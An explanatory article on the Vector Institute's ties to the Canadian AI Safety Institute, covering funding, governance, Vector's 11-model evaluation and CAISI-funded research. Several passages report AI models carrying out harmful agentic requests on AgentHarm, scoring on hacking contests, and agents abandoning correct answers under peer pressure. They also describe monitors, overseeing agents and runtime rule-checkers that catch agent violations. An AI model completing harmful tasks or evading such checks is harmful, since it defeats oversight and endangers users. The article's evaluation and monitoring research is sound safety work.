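# The Vector Institute and the Canadian AI Safety Institute

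## The launch of the Canadian AI Safety Institute and Vector's statement

The Vector Institute is a non-profit institute in Toronto that researches artificial intelligence (AI). It opened in 2017, and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, one of its founders, is its chief scientific adviser. The federal government calls Vector, Mila in Montréal and Amii in Edmonton Canada's national AI institutes. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), also in Toronto, runs the federal research strategy that helps fund them.

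Most of Vector's senior researchers are university professors. Vector gives them colleagues and computing power, and many also have long-term federal funding through CIFAR as "Canada CIFAR AI Chairs". The Vector Institute's *Annual report 2025-26* counted 57 faculty members, 41 of whom held these chairs. A safety project by a Vector-affiliated professor is therefore often a federally funded university project in which Vector itself may have had little involvement.

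On 12 November 2024 François-Philippe Champagne, then the federal innovation minister, launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI) at Mila's offices. Britain and the United States had announced similar bodies a year earlier. CAISI studies the risks of advanced AI systems and looks for ways to reduce them. On its website, CAISI puts these risks in two groups: synthetic content, which includes impersonation and fraud, and systems that may be dangerous or hinder human oversight.

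### Structure and money

The government built CAISI mostly from existing organisations. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal department for industry and research, leads the institute and has a dedicated office for policy and international work. A *Question Period Note* (2024) that ISED prepared for its minister describes two research streams. In one, the National Research Council, the government's research agency, carries out projects that the government directs, for example on cybersecurity. CIFAR runs the other, the CAISI Research Program, in which researchers propose projects and CIFAR funds them under a contribution agreement with ISED.

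CAISI began with $50 million over five years, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). (Sums here are in Canadian dollars unless marked otherwise.) CIFAR gets $27 million of that. The public register of federal agreements, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Grants and Contributions*, lists CIFAR's agreement as running from 8 November 2024 to 31 March 2029. The department expects broad results, with no numerical targets in the entry: new knowledge, collaboration between sectors, trained people, and material that policy makers can use.

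CIFAR is the only recipient in that entry, so whatever reaches Vector from the $27 million passes through CIFAR first. One route is research grants. *Canada just launched its own AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 2024), published on launch day, reported that some of the money would also subsidise the three national institutes to hire staff scientists for safety work. How much of this Vector received is hard to trace. The accounts in the Vector Institute's *Annual Report 2024-25* (2026) have no line for CAISI. They show $9.1 million from the older national AI strategy through CIFAR and $5 million for commercialisation through ISED, out of total revenue of $36.9 million. But that financial year ended less than five months after the launch, so the missing line is weak evidence that Vector received no CAISI money.

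CAISI can fund research, advise and test, but it is not a regulator and has no authority over AI companies. Hemmadi reported that on launch day officials were still working out which risks CAISI would test for and whether it would seek to assess models before their release.

### Vector's seats on the research council

Vector has a formal place on the CAISI Research Council, which guides CIFAR's part of the work. CIFAR named the council's members in February 2025. Brooks (2025), *CAISI Research Program at CIFAR announces council membership*, lists eleven, three of them from Vector. Nicolas Papernot, a University of Toronto professor who works on security and privacy in machine learning, co-directs the program with Catherine Régis, a law professor at the Université de Montréal and member of Mila. Sheila McIlraith, also a University of Toronto professor, studies how AI systems make sequences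 of decisions and how to keep them compatible with human aims. The third, Deval Pandya, was Vector's vice president of AI engineering.

Vector and Mila each had three members and Amii had two, so the national institutes held eight of the eleven seats. CIFAR, the National Research Council and the University of British Columbia had one each.

Pandya was the only executive among the three from Vector, and he has since left to found a company, so it is unclear whether Vector's management is still represented on the council. Papernot and Régis were still co-directors in January 2026, when CIFAR published *A year of impact for AI safety in Canada* (2026).

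In its announcement of the co-directors, Brooks (2024), *Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis appointed Co-Directors of the CAISI Research Program*, CIFAR described the council's power in two ways that don't quite match. It first gave the council, chaired by the co-directors, the task of advising and guiding CIFAR. Further down, it said the council would meet monthly "to set priorities and make funding decisions". Those decisions covered Catalyst Grants, which pay for short projects, and Solution Networks, which are larger teams. Most likely, the council picks the projects and CIFAR, as the legal recipient of the money, approves and pays for them. If so, Papernot, a Vector-affiliated professor, has real influence over who gets the grants because he helps lead the council, but he holds it as a scientist appointed by CIFAR rather than on Vector's behalf.

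The arrangement risks conflicts of interest because Canadian AI safety is a small field, and most of the council comes from the institutes whose researchers apply for the money. McIlraith, for example, is also one of nine members of Vector's community who joined the program in 2025-26, according to Vector's report for that year. Research funders usually make members step out when the group discusses their own or a close colleague's application, and CIFAR may well do so here. But its announcements of the council and the co-directors contain no conflict-of-interest rule and no explanation of who decides when a co-director's own institute has an applicant, so outsiders can't check how CIFAR handles such cases.

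### What Gaffney promised

Vector's public welcome to CAISI was a two-sentence statement that Tony Gaffney, then Vector's president and chief executive, gave to CIFAR. CIFAR published it in its launch-day release, *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* (Brooks, 2024), alongside quotations from the heads of Mila and Amii.

Gaffney opened by claiming that Vector is "home to some of the world's leading AI trust and safety researchers". This is fair. Hinton had won the Nobel Prize in Physics the month before and had warned about the dangers of AI for some time, and Papernot's appointment a month later also fits the claim. But the word "home" needs qualification, because these people mostly hold university posts and the universities could say the same of them.

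Gaffney wrote that Vector "looks forward to advancing this expertise" with CAISI and has a commitment to "sharing this guidance globally". These promises are loosely worded. Looking forward to something is weaker than agreeing to do it, and the first sentence mentions expertise but no guidance, so a reader can't tell what Vector meant to share. The rest is a hope that nobody could hold an institute to, for a world in which what AI makes possible is trustworthy, safe and "aligned with human values".

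Gaffney named no sum of money, project, product or date. He also did not mention regulation, although the government's bill to regulate AI, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, was before a parliamentary committee at the time. These omissions are not very significant, because such quotations are a courtesy and rarely contain commitments that can be checked. Readers can later check only whether Vector worked with CAISI and whether it shared safety guidance beyond Canada.

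The other two chief executives were no more specific. Valérie Pisano of Mila called the launch an important step towards understanding and trusting AI systems. She said that many Mila researchers already worked on these questions and that she was pleased to contribute. Cam Linke of Amii wrote mainly about the economy, saying the program would make Canada "the top destination for secure AI adoption" and attract investment from around the world. Linke made no offer on Amii's behalf. Gaffney's statement is closer to Pisano's, and it is the only one of the three that includes a commitment to share work internationally. Pisano could cite several years of Mila's work with international organisations.

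Mila also published a longer release that day. As host of the event, Mila (2024) reported that more than 30 professors and 50 researchers there worked at the intersection of trust, security and AI. Vector seems to have published nothing comparable. The Vector Institute's *Vector's media and brand centre* page lists eight announcements for 2024, including a bank sponsorship and a report on the job market, but none about CAISI. The list is incomplete because it also omits the institute's 2023 safety principles, which Vector filed under "Insights", so a blog post or social media message about CAISI could also be missing. The federal government's release named Vector as a source of expertise and quoted Yoshua Bengio, Mila's scientific director, but nobody from Vector.

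### The principles of 2023 and the silence of 2026

Vector had been much more explicit seventeen months earlier. On 14 June 2023, a few months into the public excitement over chatbots, the Vector Institute (2023) published six "AI trust and safety principles" and invited other organisations to build their own policies on them. They draw on the approach of the OECD, the club of mostly rich countries. In brief:

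1. AI should benefit humans and the planet. Vector attached to this an explicit refusal to develop lethal autonomous weapons or manipulative methods of driving engagement.
2. AI systems should reflect democratic values, including human rights and the rule of law.
3. They must respect people's privacy and security.
4. They should stay robust, secure and safe throughout their life cycles, which requires continual assessment of their risks.
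5. Oversight should include responsible disclosure, so that people can understand and challenge what a system decides.
6. Organisations should be accountable for the systems they run, and government legislation and regulatory frameworks "are necessary".

The introduction mentions "short-term and existential risks", and Vector promised to update its own code of conduct to match. Gaffney's two sentences seem insubstantial compared with this text, especially on regulation, where Vector had taken a clear position that it didn't repeat in November 2024. Nothing suggests that Vector had changed its position, and its engineers later based a handbook for developers of AI products on the same principles.

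On 4 June 2026, Prime Minister Mark Carney launched a new national strategy, AI for All. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* calls its first pillar "Protecting Canadians and Safeguarding Democracy". The government pledged $50 million to the Canadian AI Safety Institute. Digital Watch's *Canada expands AI strategy with safety measures* described this as money for work on emerging risks, technical research and transparent evaluations of AI models. For the national AI institutes, McLauchlan (2026), in *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*, counted about 70 additional research chairs and $130 million to turn AI research into businesses.

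Five days later Vector responded with *Vector welcomes Canada's AI Strategy* (2026), which discusses global competition, the start-ups Vector had introduced to Carney, the adoption of AI by medium-sized businesses, and a national AI literacy programme that particularly pleased the institute. The statement does not mention safety or CAISI. It uses the word "trust" once, to refer to the trust that Vector's public and private partners have placed in the institutes.

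This is decent evidence of what Vector wanted to emphasise that week. The emphasis fits the institute's formal mission, which is to lead Ontario's efforts on AI-based "innovation, growth and productivity" and does not mention safety. It may also reflect a change in leadership, since Glenda Crisp had replaced Gaffney in April 2025, though one short statement can't establish that.

It is poor evidence that Vector had lost interest in CAISI. Vector's 2025-26 annual report, finished after the strategy came out, names the nine people in the CAISI program in a passage headed "Building safer AI". The report also covers Vector's tests of 11 AI models. Others shared Vector's emphasis. In the remarks McLauchlan quoted, Pisano talked about talent and economic impact, and Linke talked about getting breakthroughs out of the laboratory.

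### Criticism of the design, and the turn to adoption

Some of the earliest outside criticism of CAISI came from Da Mota and Cass-Beggs (2024), two researchers at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. In *Initial Takeaways from the Canadian AI Safety Institute Launch*, they welcomed the institute but wanted it to concentrate on the gravest global risks, such as people losing control of advanced AI, because countries can deal with those only by working together. They also asked for research on governance, including who should decide when a developer may build a system with dangerous capabilities.

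Papernot and Régis had different priorities. *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* (Lowey, 2025) reports a webinar at which they explained that the program would begin with known and emerging risks, including deepfakes, misinformation, privacy and bias, and leave the possible threat to human survival for later. Elissa Strome, who runs the national AI strategy at CIFAR, had told Hemmadi that CAISI "can't ignore" existential risks but that bias and disinformation were urgent. These statements answer the charge that existential risks were being neglected, but only partly answer da Mota and Cass-Beggs, who objected to the order of priorities. By contrast, Melika Carroll of Cohere, a Toronto AI company, wanted CAISI to focus on "real-world risk and applications", and argued that start-ups would be more likely to submit to tests on issues their customers care about.

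The reply is stronger on governance. Régis is a scholar of AI regulation, and CIFAR worked with a University of Waterloo institute to plan a special issue of the journal *Canadian Public Policy* on AI safety.

The gap between public and private funding is a harder problem. CIFAR's $27 million comes to about $6 million a year over its term, while Amazon alone expected capital spending of around US$25 billion a quarter in 2025, most of it for AI. Régis conceded to Lowey's audience that the gap had no easy solutions, and argued that it would widen further if governments stopped paying for independent research. Papernot suggested cryptographic methods that could let a regulator verify a property of an AI system while the developer bears the cost of the testing. But CAISI isn't a regulator, and the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act had died in January 2025, when the prime minister prorogued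 Parliament.

By mid-2025 many governments had shifted their attention from safety to adoption, meaning getting businesses and the public to use AI. Régis told The Canadian Press that the shift worried her, though she thought Canada could use its strength in research as a form of soft power (iNFOnews, *Safety institute announces research projects as global focus shifts to AI adoption*). The co-directors usually answer that safety and adoption depend on each other. Papernot said at the webinar that "Safety is a prerequisite to being able to adopt AI", and Régis argued that people won't adopt AI they believe to be unsafe. At the launch, Champagne had similarly presented CAISI as a way to build trust and so raise productivity. Adoption was part of the argument for CAISI from the start, so it is hard to call the later emphasis on it a betrayal of the original plan.

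The argument works for risks that customers notice, such as leaked data or biased decisions, but much less well for a rare catastrophe that would deter nobody until it happened. The 2026 strategy does not resolve this tension. The Government of Canada's *Minister Solomon highlights Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) describes safety and security as "paramount". Digital Watch's *Canada launches AI for All national strategy to accelerate adoption* reports that the strategy's targets include raising AI adoption from just over 12% to 60% by 2034.

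In September 2026 a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. At a conference in Montréal the following week, Evan Solomon, the federal AI minister, did not directly answer when asked whether AI poses an existential risk, according to The Canadian Press in BNN Bloomberg's *Why are we talking about an existential threat from AI?* (2026). He said the government takes all risks seriously and cited the $50 million in new money for CAISI as proof that it had already acted. The same day he announced funding from Canada and Germany for LawZero, Bengio's non-profit, to develop safe AI. LawZero is separate from CAISI and could receive up to $300 million, six times CAISI's new money.

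The government's diplomacy has since moved back towards safety. Carney signed a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models at the United Nations on 21 September. In November, Canada joined other countries and developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere in a further declaration, as Nichols (2026) reported in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The most concrete step for CAISI itself came on 13 October, when Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026) announced that CAISI and its British counterpart would exchange information on the most advanced models and explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. The agreement gives CAISI no power to make a developer hand over a model for testing.

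## Vector's tests of 11 AI models and its work for the federal institute

On 10 April 2025, Vector published State of Evaluation, a study in which its AI Engineering team compared 11 AI models. Testing a model often doesn't require its developer's permission, because anyone can pay to use most commercial models and some companies let people download theirs. The team relied on this access. Its members are Vector staff, so the study was Vector's own work. CIFAR later presented it as an achievement of the CAISI Research Program, but that claim is harder to accept.

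### How Vector ran the tests

*This new test shows the pros and cons of major AI models* (Hemmadi, 2025) reports that five engineers began the work in the summer of 2024 and started testing around December, but the earliest test logs are from late October, before CAISI existed. Pandya, who ran the team, told Hemmadi that large companies had built their own systems for testing models but kept most of them private. Vector wanted to give smaller firms an independent comparison, and Pandya thought policymakers could use it too.

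The Vector Institute's *State of Evaluation Study* (2025) lists five open models, which anyone can download: Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, Cohere's Command R+, Mistral Large and DeepSeek-R1. The six closed models are OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and o1, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

In eleven of the 16 benchmarks, the model is graded on its answers to questions. According to the Vector Institute's *Evaluation Leaderboard*, these benchmarks cover science (ARC and the much harder GPQA-Diamond), mathematics (GSM8K and MATH), reading comprehension (DROP), common sense (WinoGrande and HellaSwag), programming (HumanEval), following instructions (IFEval), knowledge of many subjects (MMLU and MMLU-Pro) and questions about images (MMMU).

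The other five benchmarks are "agentic", meaning the model must work through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. GAIA contains tasks for a general assistant, SWE-bench Verified contains software problems to fix, two are hacking contests, and AgentHarm contains harmful requests. Vector ran all five with the same simple agent, a loop in which the model reasons, uses a tool, reads the result and repeats.

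The tests came from Inspect Evals, a free collection that Vector built with the UK AI Security Institute and Arcadia Impact. According to the UK institute, agent benchmarks used to be slow and complicated to set up. The collection lets researchers install them as one package. By July 2025 it held more than 70 evaluations, according to *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository* (2025). Vector did much of its work on the collection in 2024, so its best-documented safety work with a foreign government mostly predates CAISI.

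Vector released the code, the questions, the models' responses and a log of every run. It also worked with Google DeepMind to publish and independently check that company's tests for dangerous capabilities. In its press release, the Vector Institute (2025) called this openness a first "for this kind of research". The longer article makes a narrower claim, that no independent organisation had released results from this set of benchmarks, which is less impressive than it sounds because Vector chose the set.

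### The scores

The openness lets outsiders check Vector's account of the study, and the published scores don't support parts of it. *Test*, a set of proposed changes to the leaderboard's code by the user jwilles, shows the full file of scores. (The user name fits John Willes, the engineering manager who led the study.) The file also covers 11 models, but it includes OpenAI's o3-mini instead of Qwen. Vector wrote that it had tested every model on all 16 benchmarks and that the agentic ones were difficult for all 11 models. The file has agentic scores for only five models, and only three have a score on every test. Vector may have run tests that it left out of the file.

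There are small errors too. The link to DeepSeek-R1's log for the easier ARC test leads to a file from October 2024, three months before DeepSeek released the model. Command R+ has a log with the same name, so somebody probably copied the wrong link.

These are the results for the five models with agentic scores, in per cent:

| Model | MMLU-Pro | GAIA | SWE-bench Verified | InterCode hacking contest | AgentHarm (lower is safer) | AgentHarm, harmless tasks |
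|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 84.5 | 41.1 | 0.4 | 84.8 | 8.8 | 72.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.6 | 33.8 | 6.7 | 85.6 | 14.8 | 80.1 |
| o3-mini | 79.2 | 27.0 | 0.2 | 82.8 | 12.4 | 54.3 |
| GPT-4o | 74.5 | 16.6 | 1.2 | 63.8 | 50.0 | 82.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 75.6 | 13.8 | 0.4 | 52.9 | 29.0 | 59.6 |

Closed models generally did better than open ones. The exception was DeepSeek-R1, which scored 83.8% on MMLU-Pro, less than a point behind o1. Cohere's Command R+, the only Canadian model, came last on ten of its 12 tests.

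The software scores are so low that they mostly reflect how Vector ran the tests. It used a general agent and concluded that software work needs a specialized one. Willes told Hemmadi that three evaluators could run the same benchmarks and "come back with different results".

Only AgentHarm directly measured whether a model behaves safely. A high score means the model carried out much of a harmful request. A model can score low because it refuses or because it is incompetent, and the harmless tasks help distinguish the two. o1 completed most of the harmless work and very little of the harmful work, so it was evidently refusing. Gemini 1.5 Pro looks much safer than GPT-4o, but it did far worse on the harmless tasks, so some of the difference is probably due to lack of skill.

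The two hacking contests measured a dangerous capability, so a high score on them is a reason for concern. The remaining 13 benchmarks measured ordinary ability. Vector argued that the whole study was safety work because people need to know how accurate, reliable and fair a model is before they use it. This is reasonable for accuracy, since a wrong answer in a hospital can hurt someone, but none of the 16 benchmarks tests fairness.

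All of these scores are now out of date. On a Princeton University leaderboard, an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, scored 74.5% on GAIA, where Vector's best result was 41.1%. With an agent designed for software work, the same model solved 72% of a smaller version of SWE-bench Verified. Comparing this with Vector's 6.7% exaggerates the progress, because both the agent and the set of problems differ. Still, even Claude Sonnet 4.5 is more than a year old, and Vector's table is too old to be a basis for choosing a model in December 2026. Pandya expected this and told Hemmadi that Vector could not keep testing every new release.

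### MMLU-Pro and OSWorld

Vector's publicity for the study highlighted benchmarks by two of its faculty members, Wenhu Chen and Victor Zhong, who are both assistant professors at the University of Waterloo and Canada CIFAR AI Chairs.

Chen's MMLU-Pro is a harder successor to MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options per question. Chen told Brooks (2025), in *Building safer AI with advanced evaluation methods*, that a model that can't solve a problem may still pick the right option because it looks best, so its score overstates its ability. MMLU-Pro therefore has ten options per question.

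Suppose a model can solve 60% of the questions and picks answers at random for the rest. With four options, it gets a quarter of the remaining 40% right, which adds 10 points for a score of 70%. With ten options, it gains only 4 points and scores 64%. In general, a model that can solve a share *k* of the questions scores *k* + (1 − *k*)/*n* when there are *n* options.

Guessing also narrows the gaps between models' scores. A second model that knows 70% of the answers would score 77.5% with four options and 73% with ten. Its true lead of 10 points shrinks to 7.5 points on the first test and 9 on the second. Vector's results have this pattern. GPT-4o led Llama 3.1 by 4 points on MMLU and by almost 8 on MMLU-Pro.

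Guessing can't explain most of the change, though. Command R+ scored 69.5% on MMLU. By the formula, it answered about 59% of the questions without guessing, so it should have scored about 63% with ten options, but it scored 44%. The 19-point gap must come mainly from harder questions and more convincing wrong answers.

Zhong's OSWorld tests whether a model can use a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer, to do things an office worker might do, such as browse the internet, run software or create a document. Zhong's group then built the Computer Agent Arena, where some people write instructions for a model and others judge how well it carried them out. The tasks keep changing, which makes it harder for developers to train a model on them in advance.

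The study used MMLU-Pro and MMMU, both of which Chen developed. Vector's article names OSWorld among the 16 benchmarks, but the study almost certainly did not use it, because it appears in neither the leaderboard's list nor the file of scores. Someone at Vector probably confused the benchmarks its researchers had created with the ones its engineers had run.

CIFAR described the work of Chen and Zhong as a contribution to AI safety. That is generous, because both benchmarks measure ability, and a model that uses a computer well can do more damage with one. But the benchmarks are useful to a safety institute because it needs to know what a model can do. Brooks did not credit CAISI with either benchmark.

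### CIFAR's claim to the study

In January 2026 CIFAR announced its review of the CAISI Research Program's first year. In the announcement, CIFAR praised "many extraordinary projects awarded in 2025" and gave three examples, including Vector's study. It reported a total of 12 projects and $2.4 million for the year.

The study can't be one of the 12 projects. CIFAR announced ten Catalyst Projects at $100,000 each in June 2025 and two Solution Networks at $700,000 each in November, which account for all 12 projects and the whole $2.4 million. Vector had also published its study two months before CIFAR announced the first grants. When CIFAR (2026) raised the count to sixteen the following month, it added a group of new research projects, so the study can't be one of those either.

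More charitably, CIFAR may have paid the institutes separately, through the planned subsidies for safety scientists, and then listed their work next to the grants. At the launch, Brooks wrote that CIFAR would steer the program in "close collaborations" with the three national institutes. The announcement's other examples include Mila's AI Safety Studio, which works on the risks of companion chatbots and doesn't fit among the 12 projects either. Amii set up a five-person safety team in 2025. Lefaivre Škopac (2026), in *Amii Trust & Safety*, described the team's progress as made "in tandem with" the CAISI program but didn't say who paid for it.

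There is no public confirmation that Vector received money of this kind. A later briefing note from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada on what CIFAR had funded listed the ten projects and two networks, but no payments to the institutes. Vector's press release for the study named its funders as Ontario, the federal AI strategy and industry sponsors. Vector's accounts to March 2025 show that "other revenue" rose from $0.8 million to $2.6 million, with no breakdown. That revenue could include CAISI money, but it could also have come from many other sources.

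Vector doesn't seem to regard the study as CAISI's either. In its 2025-26 annual report, Vector presented the study as its own work, well away from the passage on the CAISI program. Even if some CAISI money arrived in early 2025, it can only have helped to finish a project that Vector had planned and begun without it. CIFAR could fairly have called the study a partner's achievement, but it was wrong, or at best very imprecise, to call it a project "awarded in 2025".

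### What reached the federal institute

Hemmadi reported that by April 2025 Vector was "working with" CAISI, but did not say on what. Pandya, Vector faculty members Jeff Clune and David Duvenaud, and Vector affiliate David Lie also joined the Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group, which advises federal officials on the risks of AI, though such advice rarely leaves a public record.

On 8 July 2026, the Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI) posted its first advice for people who test AI models, *What information should AI evaluators share?* It is part of a series by members of an international network of government institutes. CAISI asks evaluators to state the purpose of a test, describe the method, identify the exact model and settings, report how uncertain the results are, and disclose any relationship with the developer. It advises them to be open by default but to withhold material that would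 help an attacker, and to keep part of each test secret so that developers can't train new models on the answers.

The most practical advice is to account for uncertainty when comparing models' scores. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, CAISI calculates that its score on similar questions could plausibly lie between 74% and 89%. A model that answers 87 correctly may therefore be no better.

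Few evaluators publish as much about their methods as Vector, but its file of scores has no margins of error, and some of the tests were very small. In the second hacking contest, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 61.5% and o1 scored 46.2%. All the scores on that test are multiples of one thirteenth, which suggests 13 challenges, of which Claude solved eight and o1 six. The plausible ranges are roughly 36% to 82% for Claude and 23% to 71% for o1, which are too wide to show which model was better at hacking. On the easier ARC test, ten of the 11 models scored between 97% and 100%, so the test is nearly useless for telling them apart.

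Cohere was sponsoring Vector when Vector tested Cohere's model, Command R+. Vector mentioned the sponsorship in a feature on Cohere but did not discuss it as a possible conflict of interest. The model's poor results suggest that the sponsorship did not bias the tests in Cohere's favour.

Nothing indicates that Vector helped write the July advice. CAISI named no individual authors and did not mention Vector, and the UK AI Security Institute credits the piece to CAISI alone. Vector's experience would have been relevant, but most testing specialists would make similar recommendations, so the overlap between the advice and Vector's work is weak evidence that Vector was involved. The department's description of 13 government-directed projects does not mention Vector either, although some of them develop benchmarks and evaluations.

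Vector's clearest direct contribution to CAISI is guidance on AI agents. University of Toronto and Vector researchers wrote it and CAISI published it, according to the University of Toronto's *U of T and Vector researchers develop guidance on AI agent containment*, which appeared by 1 December 2026.

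## Short research grants to Vector-affiliated researchers

Most of the research that links Vector to CAISI comes from professors with grants from CIFAR. Between June 2025 and March 2026, the CAISI Research Program funded 22 short projects across Canada, and five have a leader whom CIFAR lists as affiliated with Vector. As of December 2026, only one published paper seems to credit any of these five grants. Some of the researchers have published closely related work without mentioning CAISI, so it is often hard to tell what the grants paid for.

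The first three grants were among the $100,000 Catalyst Projects of June 2025. Each was to last one year and support up to two postdoctoral researchers (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*).

### Hadfield's debates about norms

Gillian Hadfield is an economist and legal scholar who studies how AI agents could fit in with human social rules. Developers usually train a model towards a fixed set of preferences, but norms differ between groups and change over time. Hadfield's project uses debates between AI agents to test and improve their reasoning about norms. The plan was to train the agents with reinforcement learning, in which they learn by trial and error from rewards.

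Hadfield and co-authors have published two papers on debate since the award. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) tested whether debate makes models more accurate. Three models answered a question, read each other's reasoning and answered again, for two rounds. The team compared the accuracy of the majority answer before and after debate for ten groups of models on three benchmarks. Debate lowered accuracy in 21 of the 30 comparisons, including all ten on common-sense questions. Many of the drops were small, but a group of one Llama model and two weaker Mistral models fell from 40% to 28% on MMLU. Models switched from a right answer to a wrong one more often than the reverse, especially when no other model agreed with them. All the models were small and are now old, so stronger ones may be less likely to abandon right answers.

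The second paper, *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026), is much closer to the grant's description. It puts a newcomer agent together with two others that follow a hidden rule, such as replacing "because" with the made-up word "brimble". If the newcomer follows the rule, the others share their reasoning on a hard multiple-choice question, which helps it find the answer. Otherwise they reply only "No response." The newcomer has to work out the rule by watching and taking part. The 48 rules are deliberately silly so that models are unlikely to have learned them in training.

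The newcomer mostly failed to learn the rule from its memory of the last ten debates alone, even when it ran on a leading model. The researchers then added a component that edits the newcomer's answers to fit the group's norms. This helped considerably, but the agents also copied habits that nobody enforced. In one case, the rule was to include a certain symbol, but individual agents also had habits such as using the word "velmish", and the newcomer's component treated all of these as compulsory.

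Wynn and colleagues then made copying a disadvantage by capping answers at 200 words and giving the other agents wasteful habits, such as writing a sonnet first. The newcomer still copied these habits. With the strongest model in the added component, the newcomer's accuracy and rule-following both fell by more than half. Children also copy pointless actions, but psychologists have found that they copy less when it puts them at a disadvantage.

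This is good evidence that the agents imitated others without working out which behaviour mattered. It may understate how well they would learn more sensible norms, because a model can often guess the reasons for those. Wynn and colleagues defend the use of arbitrary norms by pointing out that real societies enforce plenty of them, such as dress codes. The study does more to test agents than to improve them, though the grant was meant for both. The agents learned from examples in their prompts, without reinforcement learning.

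Neither paper credits the CAISI grant. The first acknowledges resources from Ontario, the federal government "through CIFAR" and Vector's sponsors. This is probably Vector's standard acknowledgement rather than a CAISI credit, since McIlraith's group uses almost the same sentence. The second paper names no funder in its closing statements, but the grant probably paid for some of it because their subjects match. The first paper appeared only three months after the award, so the team had probably begun it before the award. The first paper's code is public, and the team promised to release the code for the second on publication.

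### Aspuru-Guzik's chemistry laboratories

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses an experiment, automated equipment carries it out, and the software uses the result to choose the next one. Laboratories increasingly let language models give the instructions. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), these models must be more reliable than a chatbot, because a wrong command can damage equipment or create a physical hazard.

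Alán Aspuru-Guzik, a University of Toronto chemist and computer scientist, proposed a safety system for such laboratories that borrows from aviation. It combines a recorder like an aircraft's black box, a group of AI agents that oversee the work, and a computer model, or "digital twin", that mirrors conditions in the real laboratory.

CIFAR's description is short, but the parts would presumably work together as follows. If an AI agent ordered a robot to overheat a flask, the digital twin would show the temperature approaching a dangerous level, and the overseeing agents would cancel the order. If they failed to, the recorder would still have the commands and sensor readings, so investigators could find out what went wrong. Hadfield's first debate paper is a reason to be careful with the overseeing agents, since models in a group can persuade each other to abandon a correct answer. The recorder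 doesn't have this weakness, but it helps only after an accident.

No design, data or benchmark from this project seems to be public, and no paper appears to credit the grant. Aspuru-Guzik's group has worked on laboratory safety. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026), a paper from the university's Acceleration Consortium, cites two of the group's publications on the subject. One describes El Agente Seguro, an AI agent for chemical safety, which sounds similar to the planned oversight. But the paper's acknowledgements name a different funder, the Canada First Research Excellence Fund.

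Reevely (2023), in *U of T's Alán Aspuru-Guzik on robot labs, his massive research grant*, reported that that fund had awarded the University of Toronto $199.5 million for self-driving laboratories, in work led by Aspuru-Guzik. That is about 2,000 times the Catalyst grant. The Catalyst grant could still matter because its purpose is safety, but with so much other money available, nobody outside the group can tell whether CAISI caused any particular piece of safety work.

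### McIlraith's formal rules

Companies that use AI agents usually put their rules in the prompt and rely on the model to follow them. This works less well as the number of rules grows. Sheila McIlraith, a member of the CAISI Research Council, proposed writing the rules in a form that software can check and people can read. One planned tool would extract formal rules from a training manual.

Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, give an example for a customer-service agent: "Do not ship the product until after payment is confirmed." To formalise it, a programmer first picks out the events that matter, here *paid* and *ship*. Each is either true or false at every step of the agent's work. The rule then becomes a formula in linear temporal logic, a notation for the order of events:

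(¬*ship* U *paid*) ∨ □¬*ship*

The symbol ¬ means "not", U means "until", ∨ means "or" and □ means "always". The formula means that the agent does not ship until the customer has paid, or it never ships. The second half covers customers who never pay.

The software reads the agent's log one step at a time and works out what the rule still requires. Until the customer pays or the agent ships, the formula stays the same and the verdict is open. If the customer pays first, the rule is satisfied and the agent can ship at any time. If the agent ships first, no later action can undo the violation, so the software reports it and the step where it occurred.

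Another of their examples is a rule that a company must eventually pay a valid invoice. Software that applies the rule literally can never report a violation, because the payment might still come tomorrow. A company would have to add a deadline, so formalising a manual also means settling questions that its writers left open.

In their system, a language model recognises the events and ordinary software checks whether they break a rule. The team tested it on logs from three simulated settings: truck deliveries, cooking and school science experiments. With a small language model, the system found violations at least as well as the largest models did when they judged the logs on their own. It can also predict violations three steps ahead, then make the agent try again, remind it of the rule or switch to a more cautious model. For every model in every setting, at least one of these methods reduced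 violations.

The study left out the hardest part of the CAISI proposal, though. The team wrote the formulas by hand in two settings and, in the third, converted rules already in a formal language. The acknowledgements name the federal research council for science and engineering, Canada's signals intelligence agency and the program that funds McIlraith's chair, but not the Catalyst grant. McIlraith had published on related planning methods by 2011, so this line of research is much older than CAISI.

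*Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (Pitis, Alamdari and colleagues, November 2026) is the only paper that credits the grant. It presents a small AI model that checks an agent's output against many rules at once. The researchers first turn each rule into one or more yes-or-no questions, such as whether a reply cites the regulation it applies. The model reads the conversation once, then answers each question separately with yes, no or not applicable. On a single high-end chip, it answered 1,000 questions about a conversation of roughly 3,000 words in under two seconds, which is fast enough to check a reply before a customer sees it. The two systems could also work together, with the new model recognising events such as payment and the older software checking their order.

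The results are mixed:

- On artificial conversations with questions from three sets of regulations, the model was right 88.8% of the time, against 83.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. But Pitis and colleagues had trained their model on the same regulations. On two others that it had not seen, its lead shrank to about two points.
- In another test of 543 dialogues, the model picked the three rules that the agent had most likely broken and a larger model checked them. This combination scored 0.946, where 1 is perfect, against 0.922 for the larger model working alone with all the rules.
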